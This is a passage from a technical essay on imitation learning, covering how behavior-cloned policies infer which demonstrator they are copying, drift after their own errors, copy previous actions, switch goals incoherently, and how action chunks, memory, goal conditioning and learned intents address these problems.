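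Let $h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ be the history at time $t$, meaning every observation so far and every action before the present one. Behavior cloning on histories has the same kind of solution as behavior cloning on single situations, with the history in place of the situation:

$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_k P(k\mid h_t)\,\pi_k(a\mid h_t)$$

Here $P(k\mid h_t)$ is the probability that demonstrator $k$ is the one acting, given the history. If everyone starts in the same kind of situation and the world responds to everyone in the same way, Bayes' rule gives

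$$P(k\mid h_t)=\frac{w_k\prod_{i<t}\pi_k(a_i\mid h_i)}{\sum_j w_j\prod_{i<t}\pi_j(a_i\mid h_i)}$$

where $w_k$ is demonstrator $k$'s share of the recorded episodes. A demonstrator gains weight whenever the history contains an action that this person takes more often than the others do. Nobody programs this calculation into the network. But any other probabilities would predict the recordings less well, so training pushes the network toward these, however it arrives at them.

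### Why each episode looks like one person's

Let $W_t$ be the probability that a demonstrator drawn at random would take the first $t$ actions of an episode, given how the world responds:

$$W_t=\sum_k w_k\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_k(a_i\mid h_i),\qquad W_0=1$$

Putting the two earlier formulas together shows that $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=W_t/W_{t-1}$. When the policy samples its actions one after another, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these ratios, and almost everything cancels:

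$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\frac{W_1}{W_0}\cdot\frac{W_2}{W_1}\cdots\frac{W_T}{W_{T-1}}=\sum_k w_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_k(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The right-hand side describes a process that picks one demonstrator at random at the start and imitates that person to the end. The ideal policy produces episodes with exactly the same distribution without making this choice at the start. Its early actions are partly random, and they determine whom it imitates afterward.

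A memoryless policy does not stay consistent in this way. If half the drivers always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, it picks a side at random at each obstacle, and it passes ten obstacles on the same side in one episode out of 512. In a corridor where some people walk to one end and others to the other, it may turn back and forth.

The cancellation requires the network to fit the data exactly, even for rare histories, and to remember enough of the past. The user has to sample from the network's probabilities unchanged, because a lower temperature favors whatever is most common at each step. The demonstrators must also not have acted on information that the network lacks and that affects what happens next. Each of these conditions fails to some degree in practice.

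### What one slip does to the odds

Suppose half the episodes come from an expert, who slips on 1% of moves, and half from a novice, who slips on 20%. Suppose also that each player's slips are independent of one another. After $s$ slips and $c$ clean moves, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{expert}\mid h)}{P(\text{novice}\mid h)}=\left(\frac{0.01}{0.20}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{c}$$

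A slip on the first move makes the odds of "expert" 1 to 20, so its probability falls from 50% to about 5%. Each clean move multiplies the odds by only 1.24, so it takes 15 clean moves to pass even odds again. The ideal imitator's own chance of slipping rises from 10.5% on the first move to 19% on the second. A good record gives some protection. After 20 clean moves the probability of "expert" is 98.6%. One slip then lowers it to 78%, and a second slip immediately after lowers it to 15%.

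An ideal imitator does not drift toward the novice on average. Before the first move, it has a 10.5% chance of slipping, which would lower the probability of "expert" to 4.8%, and an 89.5% chance of making a clean move, which would raise it to 55.3%. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly 50%, the starting probability. The same balance holds at every later step, so half the episodes still look like the expert's.

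The slide can begin when the network makes errors of its own, beyond those it copies. Under the odds formula, a player who slips on less than about 6.6% of moves looks more like the expert over time, and one who slips more often looks more like the novice. Suppose a network gets 8% of its moves wrong on its own, whomever it is imitating. It would then slip on about 9% of moves while imitating the expert. That is above the threshold, so the history eventually favors the novice, and the network switches to imitating the novice and slips on 26% of moves. If the network's own errors affect only 3% of moves, some episodes still settle on the expert, but fewer than half.

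These calculations describe a hypothetical imitator. They show that a network's own errors could make it act more like the weaker demonstrators, but only experiments can show whether trained networks estimate skill and act on the estimate.

### Player strength in a chess model

Chess is a useful test case because players have Elo ratings, which are estimates of playing strength computed from game results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models solely to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. Unlike chess models that receive a rating as an input, these models received only the moves, so any estimate of the players' strength had to come from them. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting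 of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1300.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input, to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. Between turns 25 and 35 of a game, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. On a network of the same design with random weights, it was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the signal is in the text of the game and doesn't depend on what the network learned. The task also leaves out ratings between 1550 and 2050, where most of the games are. When Karvonen used the probe to predict the exact rating instead, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random network.

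A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe finds. To test whether the network did use it, Karvonen averaged the network's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector while the larger model played Stockfish cut the model's score from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3%, perhaps because the average player in the data, rated about 1690, was already stronger than the model.

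The most informative games began with 20 random moves. From these positions the model scored only 16.7%, and adding the skill vector raised that to 43.2%, so much of the drop came from the model not using ability it had. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which fits Karvonen's explanation that the model was predicting the moves of weak players. The posterior-weighted formula predicts this, but 20 random moves are a much cruder signal than a single mistake, and the model had not made those moves itself.

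### Errors in the context of language models

Code offers a similar test, since public code repositories contain the work of careful and careless programmers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 158 programming problems. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution for each of 30 problems, using common mistakes such as counting one step too far. They placed three other problems with their solutions before each test problem, and these solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

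*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger models wrote more correct code than the smaller ones even after buggy examples, but their performance dropped further from its level after clean examples. Better inference about the code's author would produce this larger drop. The bugs might also have confused the models as unfamiliar input, but the Codex researchers thought this unlikely to explain much, because the training data contained plenty of similar code.

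People had planted those bugs, whereas the slip example concerns a model's own record. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the slip example in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. In each turn, a language model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added the number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift toward "a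 personality that makes errors".

Other work finds the same tendency on harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. Telling the models that the attempts had failed did not remove the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, so its accuracy on a problem from a clean start only weakly predicted its accuracy after two errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

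A rival explanation is that models copy patterns from the context without inferring anything about an author. A careless programmer makes many kinds of mistakes, so inferring carelessness should raise the rate of all of them, while copying should mainly repeat the mistakes already present. The evidence favors copying to some extent. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that an error in the context made the same type of error 7 to 200 times as common in the output, depending on the type. This was a correlation in existing code, and it doesn't show whether other errors also increased. Cheng and colleagues also found that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Karvonen's result is harder to explain as copying, since the skill vector improved play without changing the moves in the record.

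A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers could contribute too. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false justification. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. As in the chess games, the models could do better than they did, but a writer of any skill level may defend an answer already given. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates this tendency by placing a "Yes" or "No", which reveals little about skill, in the model's own earlier turn and measuring the shift in its answer to a different question.

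Errors do not always lead to more errors. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a model's written reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, then had it continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and gave a wrong answer in the other 28%. Sinha and colleagues found that past errors had no effect on Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning had made those models less likely to continue a text in the most probable way, or that the models handled each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Neither explanation applies to a behavior prior trained only by imitation.

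None of these experiments used a policy trained on video. Such a policy has the same objective, so it could plausibly infer skill too, but its memory is often far shorter than a language model's.

### Six seconds of memory

VPT, the Minecraft policy of Baker and colleagues, can attend only to the recent past. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which reuses the VPT network, each of the network's four transformer blocks stores information from the past 128 steps. At 20 frames a second that is 6.4 seconds, the figure Ishida (2024) gives for VPT's view of the past in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*. Information can in principle travel further, because each block works on the stored output of the one below, but the four blocks together still reach back only 512 frames, or about 26 seconds, of the 72,000 frames in an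 hour of play.

Six seconds may be enough to recognize how someone moves the camera, but they contain few decisions that reveal skill. At one such decision per second and the slip rates above, six clean decisions raise the probability of "expert" only from 50% to 78%. A short memory weakens the slide toward novices, because each slip drops out of it within seconds. But it also prevents the policy from imitating the same person for an hour, because the policy has to keep inferring who is acting.

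Some older evidence remains visible on the screen. A player with iron tools probably knows the game, and one standing beside a finished house has probably been playing for a while. When VPT is playing, however, the tools and the house are the results of its own earlier actions. A policy that has achieved little in its first half hour has an inventory typical of players who achieve little, which could prolong the decline even after its mistakes have left its memory. This follows from the formula, but Baker and colleagues did not test it.

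### Copying the last action

Giving a policy a longer history can make it worse, for reasons unrelated to the demonstrators' skill. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A policy that repeats the previous action gets only one of these actions wrong, but on the road it never starts moving. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when people's actions are strongly correlated over time and the history makes the previous action easy to recover, as two successive video frames usually do.

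The training loss barely penalizes copying the previous action. Suppose the wait at the light lasts a minute, or 1,200 frames at VPT's frame rate. A policy could ignore the light and assign a change of action its correct average probability of one in 1,200. Its loss would be only about 0.007 nats per frame higher than that of a policy that has learned what the light means. Sampled at temperature 1, it moves off after a minute on average, whatever color the light is, and at low temperature it waits indefinitely.

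Wen and colleagues looked for copying on six simulated robot tasks. They cloned an expert policy, giving the clone a history of two observations, then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. On every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a walking robot, the prediction error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the clone. The larger the gap in predictability on a task, the less reward the clone tended to earn. Some clones trained to make a robot run never moved from their starting position.

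A policy that never switches imitates none of its demonstrators, because all of them eventually do. Early on, VPT did nothing in most frames, which looks similar, though Baker and colleagues do not describe it that way. They later found that removing only runs of three or more idle frames from the training data worked slightly better than removing every idle frame.

Opinions differ about how serious the problem still is. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and says that each instance has a separate fix, with no evidence that a fix for one works for another. But *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that the actions of recent diffusion policies often depend less on one another than the demonstrators' actions do, the opposite of what copying would produce.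 It addresses this by training the policy to predict past actions along with future ones.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, training close to 200 policies in simulation with up to 80 past observations. Long histories hurt performance on some tasks when data were scarce, but the harm shrank with more data, and a suitable network design helped. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the center of a table and later return it to where it began, which a policy cannot do reliably without memory. Long-memory policies that completed the pushing usually returned the block to the right place. Failures came mainly from bad pushing, which Agarwal and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to small datasets. They add that nobody has yet rigorously established how far copying affects diffusion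 policies. Their result is encouraging for inferring who is acting, because a policy that can remember where a block started could also remember evidence about a demonstrator.

### When the demonstrators knew something the policy does not

A policy with perfect memory and an exact fit to its training data can still draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call these self-delusions in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices but not told where the prize is opens a box at random. Because the expert always found the prize in the recordings, the model then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

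The error matters more when the policy has further choices to make. Ortega and colleagues also model a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know starts by giving each arm a 20% probability of being best. Suppose it happens to pull arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull counts as evidence for arm 3 and outweighs the missing payout, so the probability that arm 3 is best rises to 33%. The correct figure is about 8%, because the imitator pulled the arm without knowing which was best, so only the missing payout is evidence.

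In symbols, let θ be what the expert knew. The two calculations after one action $a$ and one observation $o$ are

$$\underbrace{P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{action counted as evidence}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{action treated as an intervention}}$$

each divided by its sum over θ. The second calculation leaves out the probability of the action, since the imitator's own choice cannot reveal what the expert would have known. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. With actions counted as evidence, the imitator kept repeating its earlier choices, and in two of the three runs it settled on a wrong arm. With actions treated as interventions, it tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation for a single pull shows why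 they turned out this way.

The delusion arises because θ affects the observations as well as the actions. The best arm determines both what the expert pulls and what the machine pays. Skill and goals don't cause this problem if they affect only what a person does. Given the same key presses, Minecraft responds the same way to an expert and a novice, or to someone looking for diamonds and someone building a house. The world's responses then cancel from Bayes' rule, the derivation of the mixture holds, and counting the policy's own actions as evidence keeps its episodes consistent. A policy that slips and then plays like a novice has made no false inference about the world. Ortega and colleagues likewise conclude that conditioning on one's own actions causes no delusion unless a hidden factor affects both actions and observations. They count a writer's hidden intentions as such a factor in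 language models, but in that example the same person also writes later parts of the conversation, so the intentions affect what the model observes.

Video of people contains many hidden factors that affect observations. For example, a player who saw a cave ten minutes ago digs straight toward it and finds it. If a policy trained on such video starts digging at random, it may then predict a cave below and keep digging. The cave may have been on screen earlier in the same video, but it is hidden from a policy that remembers only the last few seconds. Similarly, people using a computer click on folders because they know what is in them. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the screen shows most of what matters.

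Copying the last action has a different cause from self-delusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates the two, using the example of a policy that learns to brake whenever the brake indicator is already lit. This can happen even when the demonstrator knows nothing that the policy cannot see. More data and a better fit can in principle fix copying but not self-delusion, because even the exact solution to the prediction problem contains the self-delusion error.

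Ortega and colleagues propose letting the policy act during training while an expert who knows θ shows what the right action would have been. Recordings cannot supply these answers, and the team describes learning from recordings alone as an open problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also relies on a demonstrator who can step in. Its imitator keeps a probability for each candidate demonstrator but updates these only on actions that the real demonstrator chose, so its own slips don't affect them. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently likely candidate gives it, and asks the demonstrator to act the rest of the time. If the expert and the novice were both sufficiently likely, it would make a clean move 80% of the time, slip 1% of the time and ask for help the other 19%.

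*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes delusions about the world from uncertainty about which agent is acting. They find that this uncertainty leads to poor choices when the user asks the model for a high reward, because the model chooses its present action as if a typical demonstrator, rather than the model itself, would choose the later ones. They propose retraining the model on its own actions and their results, and prove that doing this repeatedly removes the delusions and, in the limit, leads to optimal play. By then the policy no longer imitates the people in the recordings, unless they were already playing optimally.

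## Conflicting goals and switching between them

People in the same video dataset often have different goals. In a Minecraft forest, one player is gathering wood for a house, another is hunting for food and a third is only passing through. A policy that imitates all three might chop at a tree, chase a pig and wander off without finishing anything. But human players also leave trees half chopped to chase pigs, so switching goals doesn't by itself show that the imitation has gone wrong.

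### When switching counts as incoherent

A policy is incoherent if it changes aim in ways, or at rates, that no demonstrator does. To test for this, choose a pattern $A$ that an episode either contains or does not, such as "turns back before arriving". Let $P_k(A)$ be the probability that an episode by demonstrator $k$ contains the pattern. A policy that follows one randomly drawn demonstrator per episode produces the pattern with a probability that is a weighted average of these, so

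$$\min_k P_k(A)\;\le\;\sum_k w_k P_k(A)\;\le\;\max_k P_k(A)$$

whatever the weights $w_k$. A policy whose own frequency lies outside this range is not following one demonstrator at a time. It may turn back more often than the most changeable person in the data, or less often than the most stubborn one, like the cloned driver that never leaves the red light. The pattern can also include the occasion, for example turning back when nothing new has happened.

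A policy can pass this test on one pattern and fail it on another. Suppose half the people never change their goal, while the other half have a 20% chance of changing it at each of ten opportunities in an episode. A policy that has learned only the overall rate has a 10% chance of changing its goal at each opportunity. It averages one change per episode, which is between the two groups' averages of zero and two. But it changes its goal exactly once in 39% of episodes, which is more often than either group does (0% and 27%).

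### A corridor with traffic in both directions

Suppose a corridor has positions 0 to 20. Half the people in the recordings walk from 0 to 20, the other half walk from 20 to 0, and nobody turns around. At every position in between, the recordings contain as many steps to the right as to the left, so a memoryless policy that fits them perfectly steps left or right with equal probability.

Let the policy enter at 0. Its first step takes it to 1, because everyone who starts at 0 steps right and everyone who arrives there has finished. Let $u_x$ be the probability of reaching 20 before returning to 0 from position $x$. Then

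$$u_x=\tfrac12u_{x-1}+\tfrac12u_{x+1},\qquad u_0=0,\quad u_{20}=1$$

Each value is the average of its neighbors, so the values lie on a straight line and $u_x=x/20$. From position 1, the policy crosses before returning to its starting point only 5% of the time. Every demonstrator crosses, so the policy is incoherent, even though it gives each step the same probability as the recordings do. If it continues after each return, it takes 400 steps on average to cross, while a person takes 20.

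Giving the policy a memory of its last step fixes this. If it has just come from the left, it continues to the right, and its loss at each interior position falls from 0.69 nats to zero. The fix is somewhat fragile. If the network has a 1% chance of turning round by mistake at each of the 19 interior positions, it crosses without turning 83% of the time. After a mistaken turn, its last step points the wrong way, so it walks back to where it started. However, if the people had turned back at the same rate, the policy would be imitating them faithfully.

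The current frame often reveals the goal. Minecraft is shown through the player's eyes, so the frame shows which way the player is heading, and a memoryless policy could cross the corridor by walking forward. The frame also reveals the goal once paths have separated, because a car already to the left of an obstacle will pass it on the left. But it doesn't when people with different goals see the same thing. For example, a player at an open chest may have come to store something or to take something out.

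*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) shows how much a hint in the present situation can matter. In a simple simulated task with two routes past an obstacle, the success rate was 72 percentage points higher for policies that sampled a route than for one that averaged the routes. When a small offset in the starting position indicated which route to take, the gap shrank to 13 points in one version and vanished in another. Yang did not find the same trend on other tasks.

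### Which policies commit to a side

Push-T resembles the driving example: a robot uses a round tip to push a T-shaped block onto a target. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) started several policies from a position where the tip could go round the block on either side. Their own policy, which generates actions by diffusion, went left about as often as right and kept to one side within each run. Two older methods favored one side: LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians, and IBC, which learns a score for each possible action and searches for a good one. BET, which picks from a set of action clusters at every step, did not settle on a side. Chi and colleagues explain that a policy that draws each action separately can jitter between routes, because consecutive actions can come from different ones.

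The comparison shows drawn paths from a single position, not counts, but it does show that variety and commitment are different properties. A policy that always goes left does not imitate some of the demonstrators, but it is coherent and does not necessarily perform badly. IBC covered 84% of the target on average and BET covered 70%, although the two methods differ in many ways besides commitment.

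Yang offers better evidence of how much switching hurts performance. ElevateHead groups the demonstrations by the path of the robot's hand and learns where the groups diverge. At the first such point, it picks a group at random and gives that choice to the network as an input. Yang tested it in a simulated kitchen, where people had done four chores in many different orders. The fourth version of the system picked a new group whenever the arm seemed to stall, about four times an episode. The fifth version used the same trained networks but never picked again. It completed all four chores in 45% of episodes, compared with 23% for the fourth version and 29% for BET. Yang identified the repeated choosing as the cause only after seeing the results, but the explanation is convincing because both versions used the same networks.

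Yang also counted route changes in the obstacle task. When the starting positions varied widely and the policy chose again at every step, the fourth version changed route 1.38 times per episode. Changing the rule for when to commit reduced this to 0.35 and raised success from 74% to 91%. Each demonstration followed one route, so even the improved policy switched more often than the demonstrators. Yang chose the new rule using this same task, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

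### Action chunks

Diffusion Policy commits to one route partly because it predicts a sequence of actions together, called a chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk before the policy predicts a new one. All the actions in a chunk come from one sample, so they usually belong to one route. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps at a time worked best on most of their tasks.

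Suppose a memoryless policy in the corridor predicts and executes a chunk of $h$ steps at a time, where $h$ divides 20. It enters at 0, walks to $h$ and then chooses a direction for the next $h$ steps. By the same calculation as before, it gets across before returning to 0 with probability $h/20$. Chunks of five steps raise this probability from 5% to 25%, and chunks of ten raise it to 50%. Only a chunk as long as the corridor ensures a crossing. Gao and colleagues note that chunking also does not prevent averaging. In the middle of the corridor, a network trained on squared error would average the rightward and leftward chunks and stand still.

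Long chunks make a policy slower to react. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, studied this trade-off on a line of eleven positions, with a demonstrator that walked forward but paused for several steps at the middle position. When moves always worked, a policy that executed ten steps at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of forward moves failed at random, executing five steps at a time matched the demonstrator best, and when 40% failed, executing one step at a time did. In an undisturbed simulation of Push-T, a policy called VQ-BeT scored 64% with long chunks and 49% when it chose again at every step. With strong noise added to its movements, the scores were 13% and 30%.

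Liu and colleagues try to get both benefits by choosing among samples. At every step, their method draws a batch of chunks and favors those that agree with the chunk it selected a moment earlier. In the corridor, it would draw both leftward and rightward plans and keep one that continues its current path. The method also favors chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained policy and differ from that of a half-trained one. Across seven simulated tasks, its success rate was 32% higher, in relative terms, than that of choosing a fresh chunk at every step. Favoring the previous plan could also make a policy more persistent than any of its demonstrators, but success rates don't measure that.

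Engineers have explained the value of long chunks in several ways, and whether chunking remedies incoherence or something else depends on which explanation is right. A common one is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mainly make up for missing memory. They call a demonstrator Markovian if the probabilities of that demonstrator's actions depend only on the present situation. On four simulated tasks, they trained policies that saw two frames, using data from Markovian demonstrators in one case and from demonstrators who also used the past in the other. With Markovian demonstrators, success mostly declined as the robot executed more steps at a time, and executing a single step was best. Measures against compounding errors mattered much less on the one task where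 they were tested.

An earlier study by other researchers found long chunks useful even with a Markovian demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it used too little data, or that its demonstrator failed too often. If a demonstrator fails 30% of the time and the researchers discard the failures, the remaining episodes no longer come from a Markovian policy, because whether an episode was kept depends on how it ended.

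The combined behavior of people with different goals is not Markovian either, even if each person's behavior is. Each walker in the corridor chooses the next step from only a fixed destination and the present position, but a policy that isn't given the destination has to infer it from the walker's earlier steps.

### Longer memory

If chunks substitute for memory, adding memory should make them unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues found that, with a long enough history, policies that chose again at every step performed best. Adding memory is the more attractive remedy for a policy trained on video of many people, because the policy can then keep to an aim and still react.

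A policy can be given past observations and still use them badly. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* measures the error in predicting each action from the one before, then divides the error on the demonstrations by the error on the policy's own episodes. Regression policies scored above 1, which means their actions were easier to predict from the previous action than people's were. Diffusion policies have the opposite tendency, and those given 16 past observations scored between 0.01 and 0.1. Training them to predict past actions as well brought the ratio close to 1. It also raised success from under 30% to nearly 100% on two long tasks that required memory.

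This ratio is close to a practical test of incoherence. In the corridor, a person's next step is perfectly predictable from the last one, while the memoryless copy is equally likely to step either way, whatever its last step was. But the ratio also falls if a policy's hand shakes on the way to a fixed goal, so it doesn't distinguish changes of goal from unsteady movement.

A policy may also track past events correctly in human recordings but not in its own episodes. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code and checked whether its network kept track of how many buttons it had pressed. Networks trained to predict short chunks tracked the count on new human-like recordings but were close to guessing on the policy's own episodes. Longer chunks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Training the network explicitly to report the count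 improved its accuracy on the recordings, but on the robot's own episodes accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, which cover too few of the histories that a robot creates by making mistakes.

The same could happen with goals. A policy that accurately infers people's goals from human play might misjudge its own after a few clumsy moves and switch to a different one. *WorldToken* (2026) also suggests that longer histories may make a policy more sensitive to differences between the demonstrations and its own behavior. Yet its policies did rely on their history, since cutting it from ten steps to one or two lowered success for all 50 of them.

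Mark and colleagues address this by showing the policy only a few key past frames, such as the moment when a button was pressed. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) picks the frames. This raised success on real robots by 70% over the best alternative. However, someone has to specify which events matter for each task, and it's not obvious which moments reveal what a Minecraft player is trying to do.

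### Goals taken from later frames

A more direct remedy is to give the policy a goal as an input. Nobody has labeled the goals in most video, but every recording shows what happened next. Training can therefore pick a later frame of the same recording, present it as the goal and ask the policy to predict the action that the person took on the way there:

$$\min_\theta\;-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\,g),\qquad g=o_{t+j}$$

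Here $o_t$ is the present frame and $o_{t+j}$ is the frame $j$ steps later. In the corridor, everyone who stood at 10 and later stood at 20 had stepped right. Even a policy without memory crosses every time if it is given a picture of position 20.

Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*. They asked people to operate a simulated robot with no assigned task, opening drawers and moving objects as they liked. The last moment of each short stretch of play served as its goal. Because people reach the same goal in different ways, the policy also received a learned code for the way the person reached it. Across 18 test tasks, a single policy succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, while separate policies trained on demonstrations of each task averaged 70.3%.

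Two later systems brought the idea to Minecraft. For *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned VPT to pursue goals taken from later in the same episode. Each goal is a numerical summary of a short clip, and a second network converts written instructions into such summaries. STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. For *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder to compress a stretch of play into a code from which the policy had to reproduce the player's actions. A user can then show GROOT a video of the desired behavior. GROOT won 70% of comparisons with the best earlier general-purpose Minecraft agent. The robot policy π0.7 similarly accepts images of subgoals.

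These methods do not specify where the next goal comes from. If a person supplies it, the policy no longer has to choose between the demonstrators' aims. If a second network chooses it from the current frame alone, by imitating what people did next, the corridor problem recurs in that network. The policy then walks steadily toward a destination that keeps changing.

A later frame is also not necessarily what the person wanted. If a player falls into lava, every earlier step in the recording leads to the lava, and training treats it as a goal successfully reached. This does little harm if nobody asks the policy to reach lava, and the recording may even teach it something about movement. But the policy learns how people ended up somewhere, which can differ from how someone would go there on purpose. GROOT's code has to help reproduce the player's actions, so it may include the player's habits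 and clumsiness as well as the goal.

### Learned intents

Another approach is to learn the goals during training and store them in a hidden variable. In *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019) used an encoder to assign each recording one category after processing the whole recording. The policy receives this category along with the present situation. At run time there is no recording to encode, so the user picks a category or draws one at random.

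They tested this with a simulated arm and demonstrations of reaching for four targets. Plain behavior cloning reached one target in 98 of 100 trials and the others in 18, 6 and 11. With the learned categories, the arm reached the target that matched the chosen category 98% of the time. Part of this gain comes from an input specifying the target, which plain behavior cloning lacked. The category stays fixed for the whole episode, so the policy cannot switch targets partway through. ElevateHead has the same limitation. If the demonstrators sometimes switched goals, both methods would produce policies that keep to one goal more consistently than any of the demonstrators.

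Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, allow the hidden variable, which they call an intent, to change during an episode. Their model has two parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\zeta(x'\mid s,x)$$

One part of the model gives the probability of an action in situation $s$ under intent $x$, and the other gives the probability that the intent becomes $x'$. Training alternates between inferring the most likely sequence of intents behind each recording and fitting both parts to those sequences. The model therefore learns both what people do under each intent and when they switch intents.

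In a simulated task with three landmarks to visit in any order, the scripted demonstrator earned a reward of 22.3, IDIL earned 20.6, and behavior cloning earned −7.1. IDIL matched the demonstrator when Seo and Unhelkar labeled the intents in a fifth of the recordings. IQ-Learn is a fairer comparison than behavior cloning because, like IDIL, it trains by acting in the simulation. It doesn't model intents, and it earned 6.1, with large differences between runs.

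But high reward is weak evidence that the model has found people's real intents. When trained on recordings of people moving boxes, IQ-Learn earned about as much reward as IDIL, and both did about as well as the people. So Seo and Unhelkar also checked the inferred intents against labels, again after labeling a fifth of the training recordings. IDIL inferred the right intent 93% of the time in the landmark task but only 60% of the time on the human recordings, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

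The method needs a finite list of possible intents, which Seo and Unhelkar name as its main limitation. A list may suffice for moving boxes, but probably not for everything people do in Minecraft or on a computer. The model also applies the same rule for changing intent to everyone. If some people rarely change intent and others often do, it can learn the average rate and produce the pattern from the earlier example, where episodes with a single change of intent are more common than in either group.

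### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another

All these remedies assume that a person's goal can be inferred from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is never enough to determine the goal. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's competence, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and wants to recover $R$.

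Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behavior, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the person's policy. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows the whole policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behavior can also reproduce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the person's policy π. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is always zero. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person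 does and 0 for everything else, which implies that everyone is perfectly competent and wants exactly what they get.

A further rival reverses all of a person's wishes. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

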